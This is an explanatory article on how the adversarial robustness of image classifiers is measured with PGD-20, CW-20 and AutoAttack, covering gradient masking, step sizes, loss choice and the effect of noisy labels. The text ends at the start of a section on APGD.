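# Measuring the robustness of adversarially trained models with PGD-20, CW-20 and AutoAttack, and what noisy labels do to the measurement

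## What does it mean to measure a model's robustness?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving the right answer when somebody deliberately alters its input by a small amount. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. Without special training, these programs are fragile. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) attacked an ordinary network that classified 93% of its test images correctly. The network's accuracy fell to 0% when the attack changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

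The standard remedy is adversarial training, which trains a classifier on inputs perturbed to raise its loss (the number that training is designed to reduce), so that it learns to classify them correctly. To test the result, researchers attack the trained model and measure the percentage of test images it still classifies correctly. This percentage behaves differently from an ordinary test score. Researchers mostly use three attacks, PGD-20, CW-20 and AutoAttack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) still reports robustness under PGD, the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack and AutoAttack.

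### An adversarial example in numbers

The common test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, so to a computer it is a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. An attacker adds a small perturbation δ to this list. The perturbation budget ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed to any number in the list, so $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so a value of 120 out of 255 can become anything from 112 to 128.

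An adversarial example is a picture that has been changed by no more than the budget allows and that the classifier gets wrong. This definition only makes sense if the change does not alter the picture's true class. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, therefore uses budgets from earlier work that chose them to be small enough to preserve the true class.

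The attacker in these tests normally has the model's weights and gradients, which is called white-box access. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend this assumption with the principle from cryptography that a defence should hold even against someone who knows exactly how it works. A model that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who can only submit images and see the outputs.

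Take a photograph of a cat. The network gives each class a score, its logit, and picks the class with the highest one. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Suppose that seven of the ten classes score too low to matter. The other three might look like this before and after an attack:

| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
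|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4.0 | 72% | 3.1 | 37% |
| dog | 3.0 | 26% | 3.6 | 61% |
| frog | 0.5 | 2% | 0.4 | 2% |

The logit margin is the logit of the labelled class minus the highest logit of any other class:

$$m(x, y) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x)$$

Here the margin falls from 1.0 to −0.5, and the model's answer changes when the margin changes sign. The cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, rises from 0.34 to 1.00, but it reflects the change of answer less directly. The loss can also change when the decision doesn't. Multiplying every original logit by ten would leave each decision the same but raise the cat's probability from 72% to above 99.99%. The main difference between PGD-20 and CW-20 is that PGD-20 tries to raise the cross-entropy, while CW-20 tries to lower the margin.

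### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one formula with a maximum nested inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here θ denotes the model's weights, x a training image, y its label and L the loss. The inner step attacks the model by holding the weights fixed and searching for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer step then holds the perturbations fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Training repeats both steps for each batch.

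If the maximum inside the brackets were exact and its value close to zero, no permitted perturbation would fool the model. In practice, a short search only approximates the maximum. *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), for instance, uses ten steps of 2/255 per image. A low training loss is therefore evidence about the perturbations the search reached, but no guarantee about the rest.

The inner step uses the label y to determine which direction increases the loss, and the outer step trains the model to predict y. A wrong label can therefore interfere in either step, and the NoiLIn experiments flip labels in one step at a time to separate the two effects.

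*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) proposed TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training. Its loss has one term for accuracy on the unperturbed image and a second that penalises any difference between the model's output on that image and its output on the worst nearby perturbation. A tuning weight sets the balance between the two terms. Only the first term uses the label, so label noise does not directly affect the second.

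### Robust accuracy, and why an attack only bounds it

A model's true robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly for every perturbation within the budget. In terms of the margin, over n test images:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} m(x_i+\delta, y_i) > 0\right]$$

The bracket counts 1 when the worst margin is still positive and 0 otherwise, so a single bad perturbation loses the image.

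The allowed perturbations include zero, so an image that the model misclassifies unaltered also counts as a robust error. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. The TRADES paper writes robust error as the sum of natural error and boundary error, where boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that a perturbation within ε could make it misclassify. Suppose a model classifies 84 of 100 images correctly, and such a perturbation exists for 34 of those. Its robust error is 16 + 34 = 50%, and its robust accuracy is 50%. Some papers instead report an attack success rate, which is easy to confuse with robust error. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines this rate over only the images that the model initially classifies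 correctly, so an attack that succeeded on all 34 would have a success rate of 34/84, or about 40%.

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, but clean accuracy is otherwise a poor predictor of it. In the TRADES paper, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs between 0 and 1, divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has a clean error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error and a robust error of 50%.

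Nobody can compute true robust accuracy by checking every permitted perturbation. With 17 permitted whole-number values for each of 3,072 pixel values, one CIFAR-10 image has up to about $10^{3780}$ perturbed versions. There is no known shortcut either, since the exact calculation is NP-hard (in the worst case, believed to be infeasible as problems grow) even for very small networks, as Croce and colleagues note. Researchers instead run an attack, which searches for a perturbation that changes the model's answer. If the attack finds one, the image is certainly not robust, but the attack can also miss one that exists. The surviving images therefore include all the truly robust ones and possibly others, so the measured score is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

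When two valid attacks on the same model and the same images disagree, the lower score is therefore the better estimate, because both scores are at or above the true robust accuracy. Averaging them would give a worse estimate, and the higher score adds no information. An attack is valid if each perturbation stays within the budget, keeps the pixels in their legal range and fools the actual model when it is run on the altered image.

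Pooling the attacks, so that an image counts as robust only if it withstands all of them, tightens the bound further. If a model has perfect clean accuracy and ten attacks each break a different tenth of the test set, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 90%, but together they break every image. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommended pooling for this reason and pointed out that even the pooled error rate is only a lower bound on the true one.

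Testing on more images reduces sampling error, which can go in either direction, but it does not correct the error from a weak attack, which always makes a model look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this error can be. One published defence had kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its original evaluation, but the paper's stronger attack reduced that to below 10%. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues stayed at about 47%, so the original scores had ranked the two models in the wrong order. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of current practice, that a high score can come from a strong defence or a weak attack and one cannot tell which from the score alone.

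They also object to quoting robust accuracy at a single budget ε. Robust accuracy is a curve that starts at clean accuracy when ε is zero and falls as ε grows. The curves of two models can cross, so a score should be reported with its budget.

Certified methods give a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy by proving, for particular images, that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. This bound is often far too low, especially for models that were not trained with certification in mind, so most published comparisons use attacks.

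### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in pixel space that raises the loss fastest. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. The term goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Carlini and colleagues stress that masking can make an attack fail without reducing the number of adversarial examples.

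Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described its classic forms:

- Shattered gradients do not exist or are incorrect, for example because the defence rounds pixel values to a few levels, so that a tiny change of input has no effect on the output.
- Stochastic gradients come from random elements in the defence, such as a random resizing of each picture. One sample of the randomness gives a poor estimate of the direction to take.
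- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs the image through a network many times over, until the signal shrinks to nothing or blows up.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The paper uses "obfuscated gradients" only for defences whose design makes masking inevitable, but other papers, including NoiLIn, use the phrase more loosely.

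Large logits alone can cause masking. Multiplying the logits of the cat example by 100 brings the cat's probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then zero, although the adversarial examples are unchanged. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published model with this fault. Dividing its logits by a constant was enough for the same attack to start working.

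Training can also produce unintended masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains that if the inner step is a crude one-step attack, a model can reach a low training loss either by becoming robust or by making that attack work badly. Gomes trained a network that did the latter. Its clean accuracy was 71%. Under the one-step attack it scored 77% at a budget of 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255, but under AutoAttack at 8/255 it scored 0%. The one-step scores alone should have raised suspicion, since true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Most cases are less obvious, and Gomes argues for treating masking as a matter of degree.

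### Wrong labels, and where they sit

The discussion so far has assumed that the label y is correct. Real labels contain mistakes, and researchers imitate them by corrupting a clean dataset at a chosen noise rate η (eta), the share of training labels that are wrong. They usually use one of two methods, and *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) describes both. Symmetric flipping replaces a label with one of the other classes, chosen uniformly at random. Pair flipping replaces labels from a given class with the same wrong class every time.

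CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats. At a noise rate of 40%, symmetric flipping and pair flipping both leave about 3,000 of them correctly labeled. Symmetric flipping spreads the other 2,000 over the nine other classes, about 222 to each, so "cat" remains by far the most common label. Pair flipping gives all 2,000 the same wrong label, such as "deer", so correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only three to two. *Self-paced Resistance Learning against Overfitting on Noisy Labels* (2021) puts the limit on the noise rate at (c − 1)/c for symmetric flipping among c classes, which is 90% for ten classes, and at 50% for pair flipping. Above these rates, the true class is no longer the most common label.

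Han and colleagues meant pair flipping to imitate annotators who confuse similar classes. It relabels examples from each class as the next class in the list, and examples from the last class as the first. On CIFAR-10, this labels trucks as airplanes, so pair flipping only loosely resembles human error.

The effect of wrong labels depends on where they are as well as how many there are. In the first situation, they are in the training data by accident. *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies this case. The same images keep the same wrong labels throughout training, and the model may eventually memorise them.

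In the second, someone flips training labels on purpose as regularisation, a handicap meant to stop the model from fitting its training set too closely. Zhang and colleagues do this in NoiLIn by drawing a fresh random set of labels to flip on each pass, so that an image with a wrong label this time will often have its right one the next. Averaged over many passes, this resembles label smoothing, which trains on targets that give most of the probability to the labelled class and spread the rest over the others. (Deliberate flipping has other uses. Jung and Szyller permanently relabel 1% or 5% of the training images to probe a defence for weak spots.)

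In the third situation, the wrong label is in the validation or test data, so it affects the measurement but not the model's weights. Robust accuracy measures agreement with the label y. If 5% of test labels are wrong, a classifier that is right about every image under every perturbation still scores 95%, because each mislabelled image counts as a failure even before the attack starts. Wrong validation labels have their effect earlier, when researchers use validation scores to choose which saved version of a model to keep. NoiLIn depends on validation scores even more heavily, since it raises the noise rate whenever robust accuracy on held-out images starts to drop. Zhang and colleagues keep 1,000 images with unflipped labels for this. Nobody added noise to those labels, but some could still be wrong, since the same paper cites earlier work that found some mislabelled images in CIFAR itself.

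## What do PGD-20 and CW-20 each measure?

PGD-20 and CW-20 each measure how often one particular local search fails to find a version of a test image that the model gets wrong. Both searches start close to the image and take 20 small steps within the perturbation budget. The steps of PGD-20 raise the cross-entropy loss, while those of CW-20 raise the margin loss, which is the logit margin with its sign reversed. A score of 51% under PGD-20 means that the model still classified 51% of the test images correctly after the search.

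### The PGD loop

PGD stands for projected gradient descent, although the attack climbs the loss instead of descending it. Mądry and colleagues write one step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $x^t$ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is a projection that brings the image back within the budget. For one test image, PGD-20 runs as follows:

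1. Random start: the attack adds a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
2. Gradient: it runs the current image through the network, computes the loss for the label y, and works backwards to find how the loss would respond to a small increase in each of the 3,072 values. The weights stay fixed.
3. Sign step: it raises a value by α where the gradient is positive and lowers it by α where the gradient is negative. The size of the gradient plays no part.
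4. Projection: it moves any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the nearest permitted value, and does the same for values outside the legal range of 0 to 255.
5. Repetition: it goes through the gradient, sign step and projection 20 times in all, and then checks whether the model still answers y.

For a pixel value of 120, a budget of 8 and a step of 2, the random start might move the value to 125.3. Two positive gradients take it to 127.3 and then 129.3, which the projection cuts back to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the value drops to 126.

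Sign steps suit a budget that limits the change to each pixel value separately. If the loss were linear in the pixels, the best perturbation would move every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient, however small that gradient was. A single step of size ε would then be enough, and this one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

The same straight-line approximation gives a rough idea of how far an image is from a wrong answer. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, use a formula of this kind from earlier work by Elsayed and colleagues. For a budget on the largest pixel change, it reads

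$$R(x) \approx \frac{m(x, y)}{\|\nabla_x m(x, y)\|_1}$$

where m is the logit margin and the denominator adds up the absolute values of its gradient over all the pixels. Suppose that an image has a margin of 1.0 and that the denominator is 50, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated distance is 0.02, or about 5/255, so a budget of 8/255 should be enough to change the answer. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies the top and the bottom by ten and leaves the distance alone.

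Neural networks are nonlinear, so the gradient at the starting image becomes less accurate as the attack changes the image. PGD therefore recomputes the gradient at every step. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. All three attacks had a budget of 8/255, and PGD used steps of 2/255.

### What the step size does

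Twenty steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by 40/255 in total, five times a budget of ε = 8/255. Twenty steps of ε/10 can move it by 16/255, which is the full width of the permitted range (2ε). The shorter steps can therefore take a value from one end of the range to the other only if its gradient keeps the same sign all 20 times. The longer steps can cross the range in eight moves, which leaves twelve for changes of direction. They are also coarser, so a value close to its best position moves back and forth by 2/255 instead of 0.8/255.

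Papers use different step sizes under the name PGD-20. *CARD* (2026), on training small robust networks with the help of larger ones, uses steps of 2/255, while *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses steps of ε/10. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) follows a third convention, which sets the step to 2.5ε/T for an attack of T steps, so that the steps always add up to 2.5 times the budget ε. For 20 steps at ε = 8/255, this rule would give a step of 1/255.

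Step size matters little on an ordinary adversarially trained model. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 100 steps with five random starts per image, using step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 (the familiar 2/255 at a budget of 8/255) and 2ε. The robust accuracy of a model from Mądry and colleagues was 44.9%, 44.8% and 46.5%, respectively. As expected, the 2ε step gave the weakest attack, because it moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range.

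On a 2019 defence by Zhang and Wang, though, the large step size did best by a wide margin. The model scored 67.4% and 66.8% under the two usual step sizes and 57.3% under the large one. Croce and Hein suspect that defences like this one reshape the loss so that following the gradient works poorly. With such a large step, PGD is closer to a random search loosely guided by the gradient, which apparently works better on these models. Testing only the two usual step sizes would have overstated the model's robustness by at least nine points.

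### Why more steps need not make a stronger attack

PGD-100 is often a slightly harder test than PGD-20. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 49.12% accuracy under PGD-20 and 47.51% under PGD-100 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a standard and fairly small image network.

Adding steps soon stops strengthening the attack, however. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss rises for a small number of steps and then levels off. Croce and Hein saw the same plateau and concluded that the number of steps is a misleading guide to an attack's strength. In *MemLoss* (2025), a CIFAR-10 model scored 52.10% under both 500 and 1,000 steps. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cuts its attacks from 100 steps to 40 on the grounds that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early and extra steps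 seldom succeed on the others.

Once the loss has levelled off, the image is near a local maximum, where no small step raises the loss much. More steps keep it there even if an adversarial example exists elsewhere within the budget. Restarting from a new random point may lead to a different maximum. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the model of Mądry and colleagues scored 93.2% under 40 steps and 91.8% under 100 steps. With 20 starts of 40 steps each, the score fell to 90.4%. Restarts don't always lower the score this much. On the MemLoss model, going from 10 starts to 20 lowered it only from 51.86% to 51.82%.

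Mądry and colleagues examined this by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The maxima it reached were far apart, but their loss values were close together, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient searches on the same loss would not do much better on those models. They acknowledge that it can't rule out a rare, isolated maximum with a much higher loss. The evidence also applies only to the cross-entropy loss.

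More steps can make the attack weaker if each step becomes shorter. Fu and colleagues tested a network trained with very heavy label smoothing and no adversarial training. They kept the total possible movement at 2ε, so the steps were ε/5 long with 10 steps, ε/10 with 20 and ε/20 with 40. The network's accuracy under these attacks was 64.01%, 74.83% and 73.15%, respectively. Fu and colleagues suggest that a longer step can jump out of a region where the gradient points the wrong way. All three scores were far too high, because an attack with 20 better-chosen starting points reduced the network's accuracy to 0.15%.

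### Two gradients on the same photograph

The loss determines which way each step goes. In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so $1 - p_y$ is the total probability of the wrong classes. Substituting this gives

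$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Each bracket is the direction that raises wrong class i relative to the labelled class. The cross-entropy gradient adds up these directions for all the wrong classes, weighting each by its probability. The margin loss has only one such direction. If k is the wrong class with the highest logit, its gradient is

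$$\nabla_x \left(z_k - z_y\right) = \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y$$

The cat photograph had logits of 4.0 for cat, 3.0 for dog and 0.5 for frog, with probabilities of 71.5%, 26.3% and 2.2%. Its cross-entropy gradient is 0.263 times the dog-against-cat direction plus 0.022 times the frog-against-cat direction. Its margin-loss gradient is the dog-against-cat direction alone. Here are both gradients at two imaginary pixels:

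| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the cat logit | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Effect on the dog logit | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Effect on the frog logit | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Cross-entropy gradient | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Margin-loss gradient | 0.05 | −0.01 |

At pixel A, the margin-loss gradient is almost four times as large as the cross-entropy gradient, but both attacks raise the pixel's value by the same step because they use only the gradient's sign. At pixel B, the attacks move in opposite directions. Raising B makes the frog much more likely, which is enough to increase the cross-entropy, so PGD-20 raises it. But raising B also slightly widens the cat's lead over the dog, the class closest to overtaking it, so CW-20 lowers B.

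With only two classes, the cross-entropy gradient would be the margin-loss gradient multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. PGD-20 and CW-20 would then take identical steps from the same start, apart from rounding. They can only disagree when more than one wrong class has some influence. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, bring this out by sorting the classes by their logits. For the cat, their version of the cross-entropy gradient is

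$$0.285\,\nabla_x(z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}}) + 0.022\,\nabla_x(z_{\text{frog}} - z_{\text{dog}})$$

which is the margin-loss gradient, scaled down, plus a correction for the less likely class.

The margin loss has the advantage that its sign shows whether the model classifies an image correctly, while cross-entropy is only loosely related to this. Suppose two perturbed versions of a cat image are within the budget. The model assigns the first 40% cat, 35% dog and 25% frog, and the second 45% cat, 50% dog and 5% frog. The cross-entropy is 0.92 for the first, which the model still classifies as a cat, and 0.80 for the second, which it classifies as a dog. A perfect search for the highest cross-entropy would therefore choose the first image and miss the adversarial example.

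At each step, CW-20 targets only the wrong class with the highest logit. If that class is dog, the attack does not target frog until frog's logit overtakes dog's, even if frog would be easier to reach in the end. Yu and colleagues make a related criticism, that leaving out the other logits may weaken the attack.

### When the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero

The weights in the cross-entropy gradient are the probabilities of the wrong classes, so the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Multiplying the logits in the cat example by 20, to 80, 60 and 10, reduces the probability of the dog to $e^{-20}$, about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. In the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use, one minus $2 \times 10^{-9}$ rounds to 1, so the weight on the cat's logit, $p_y - 1$, is exactly 0, while the dog's logit keeps its tiny weight. The attack still follows the gradient of the dog's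 logit but no longer uses the gradient of the cat's.

When the original logits are multiplied by 100, as in the earlier example of masking, the dog's weight also shrinks almost to 0. It is $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, and the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about $10^{-45}$. Backpropagation to the pixels multiplies this weight by more small numbers, and the result soon becomes exactly 0.

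PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient doesn't weaken the attack in itself. A gradient of $10^{-30}$ has sign +1 and moves the pixel by the full 2/255, just as a gradient of 10 would. But the sign of 0 is 0, so a pixel with a gradient of exactly zero stays where it is. If every entry of the gradient is zero, all 20 steps leave the image at its random starting point. The score then measures how well the model copes with random noise, which is a far easier test.

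The margin loss contains no exponentials, so multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies its gradient by 100 and leaves the signs unchanged. Yu and colleagues instead repair the cross-entropy by dividing the logits by the gap between the two highest and multiplying them by a chosen constant before computing the loss. In the cat example, the enlarged logits are 400, 300 and 50, with a gap of 100, so a constant of 1 restores the original values.

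Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran into vanishing gradients when they attacked a defence called defensive distillation. The defence trains a network on another network's output probabilities with the logits divided by a constant T, then drops the division when the network is used. The network learns larger logits to compensate for the division. With T at 100, the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Gradients rounded to zero, and the success rate of existing attacks had dropped from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, which work on the logits, succeeded on every image. T also had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example their attack found, so the defence had worked mostly by disabling the old attacks.

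Croce and Hein found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and each time ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy, using 1,000 test images and a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero with the original logits, and the measured robust accuracy fell sharply when the logits were smaller.

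A separate comparison by Croce and Hein, on the whole test set, shows how large the error was. The model's clean accuracy was 81.30%. They attacked it with six variants of PGD, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum (carrying over part of the previous step). With the cross-entropy loss, accuracy was 78.94% under all six, as one would expect if the image barely moves from its starting points. With the margin loss, accuracy was between 40.2% and 42.3%.

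The comparison covered 43 models, each attacked for 100 steps from five random starts. The variant that was most often strongest reduced accuracy to an average of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.42% with the margin loss. The gap between the two losses varied enormously between models, so the averages are not very informative. The table gives five of the CIFAR-10 results for plain PGD with steps of ε/4. Two are for models from a 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues, which replaces the usual cross-entropy loss in training.

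| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD with cross-entropy | PGD with margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.83% | 45.82% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.24% | 54.06% |
| Pang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 80.89% | 56.04% | 44.41% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 78.94% | 40.28% |
| Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training | 93.52% | 85.73% | 0.54% |

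For standard adversarial training and TRADES, the two losses give scores within about a point of each other, and either score can be the lower one. If the score is many points higher under the cross-entropy, the cross-entropy search is missing adversarial examples that the margin loss finds. The margin loss can also miss examples that the cross-entropy search finds. Croce and Hein point out that the margin loss also changes with the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient as well. AutoAttack uses a loss that avoids this problem. CW-20 has a different problem with models trained on flipped labels.

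### The original Carlini–Wagner attack

CW-20 takes its name from Carlini and Wagner but is a different attack from theirs. Carlini and Wagner set no budget. They look for the smallest perturbation that makes the model choose a particular wrong class t. In their best-known version, which measures size by the L2 norm (the ordinary straight-line distance over all the pixel values), they minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

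The first term is the size of the perturbation, and f measures how far the model is from predicting class t. The constant c sets the balance between the two. If c is too small, minimising the sum leaves the image nearly unchanged, and the attack fails. If c is too large, the attack reaches class t with a bigger perturbation than it needs. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a form of binary search to find the smallest c that works. In their comparison of loss functions, they tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each value.

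That comparison covered seven candidates for f, and the paper reports that cross-entropy was the worst because no single c works for the whole search. The gradient of the cross-entropy is tiny close to the original image and grows exponentially as the image approaches the wrong class. PGD has no c and uses only the sign of the gradient, so this argument for the margin loss doesn't carry over to CW-20.

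The original CW attack measures robustness by the size of the perturbation it finds. For randomly chosen target classes on CIFAR-10, the average L2 size was 0.33 on an ordinary network and 0.60 on a distilled one. The attack succeeded on every image for both networks, so their accuracy under attack would have been zero without a limit on perturbation size. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers* likewise reports the average perturbation size for its CW attack, alongside accuracy curves for PGD.

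Carlini and Wagner also built a version of their attack that measures a perturbation by its largest change to any pixel value, as the usual 8/255 limit does. Penalising only the largest change made the search swing back and forth between pixels, so they penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by a tenth after each round in which all the changes stayed below it. This version also searches for the smallest perturbation and has no fixed budget.

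CW-20 keeps the margin loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack but replaces the rest of the attack with PGD. Mądry and colleagues did this in 2017, running the loss through 30 steps of PGD and getting 46.8% on CIFAR-10, one point above their PGD-20 score. Fu and colleagues say most defence papers implement the CW attack this way, and their results show why the difference from the original matters. Their label-smoothed network scored 74.10% under PGD with the margin loss. Under the original L2 algorithm with a limit of 140/255, it scored 37.83% when the search began at the test image and 8.49% when it began at a black image. The two attacks limit perturbations in different norms, so the drop does not measure the difference between the algorithms alone. But an adversarially trained model fell only from 50.73% to 43.14% and 42.12%, respectively, under the same changes.

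### What kappa does

The number κ (kappa) in the formula for f sets its minimum value, −κ. The value of f falls as the score of class t rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and it reaches −κ when t leads by κ. Beyond that point the gradient of f is zero, so the search can only reduce the size of the perturbation. With κ at 0, this happens as soon as the two scores are equal, and the attack tends to produce images that only just fool the model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, notes that a slight further change may stop such an image from fooling the model.

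With a larger κ, the attack has to make the network more confident in its mistake. Carlini and Wagner wanted this for transfer attacks, in which an attacker makes adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. On MNIST, as they increased κ from 0 to 20, the share of examples that also fooled a second ordinary network rose steadily to close to 100%. For a distilled network, they needed a κ of 40.

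Some versions of CW-20 also include the floor. The attack then minimises $\max(m, -\kappa)$, where m is the logit margin. In the cat example, the margin starts at 1.0, above the floor for any κ of zero or more, so the floor doesn't affect the gradient at first. Once the attack has lowered the margin to −0.5, the gradient is zero if κ is 0, and any remaining steps leave the image unchanged. If κ is 50, the attack keeps lowering the margin, but the image counts as a robust error either way.

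So in a white-box test, the floor can't limit the attack on an image the model still classifies correctly, and a high κ doesn't by itself make the test stricter. The MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues fit this, since their model scored 94.0% under the ordinary margin-loss attack and 93.9% with κ at 50.

### Different attacks under similar names

Names like "CW" and "PGD-100" can refer to quite different tests in different papers. *Ignition Phase* (2025) and *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) both run PGD for 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Both also report an L2 CW attack, which the *Rectifying* paper limits to an L2 size of 4. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 of them by 8/255 gives an L2 size of only about 1.7, so that paper's CW attack is allowed a far larger set of perturbations than its PGD attack. A lower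 CW score would therefore be weak evidence that CW is the better search.

In *Ignition Phase*, the two PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 differ in budget as well as number of steps. PGD-20 has a budget of 8/255 and PGD-100 has one of 10/255, so a drop from one score to the other reflects both the extra steps and the larger budget. *MemLoss* uses 40 steps of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) for both losses and gives its PGD attack five random starts.

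CW-100 in *CARD* is normally an easier test than CW-20, even though it has five times as many steps. CW-20 is a white-box attack, while CW-100 makes its adversarial examples on other networks and transfers them to the model. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, for example, scored 46.8% under a white-box margin-loss attack and 78.7% when the same attack made its examples on a separately trained copy.

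Even the scores of a standard baseline vary from paper to paper. For a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, *CARD* reports 51.53% accuracy under PGD-20, while Gonçalves and colleagues report 49.12%. The clean accuracies also differ (82.50% and 85.04%), so the two trained models are not equivalent. A new method could beat the lower PGD-20 score by two points and still fall short of the higher one. Comparisons are safer within a single paper, where the same code has attacked every model.

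The baseline in *CARD* had an accuracy of 50.57% under CW-20, about a point lower than under PGD-20, and 48.04% under AutoAttack. CW-20 therefore failed to find an adversarial example that existed within the perturbation budget for at least 2.5% of the test images.

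## What does AutoAttack add?

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a test image as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein assembled it because a PGD test depends on a step size that somebody has to choose, and because a search that uses only one loss can fail badly on a particular model. The four attacks are:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, applied to the cross-entropy loss
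- APGD-T, the same search applied to a rescaled margin loss, with a separate run for each of nine wrong classes
- FAB-T, which looks for the smallest perturbation that turns the answer into a chosen wrong class, also with nine runs
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients

### APGD adjusts its own step size

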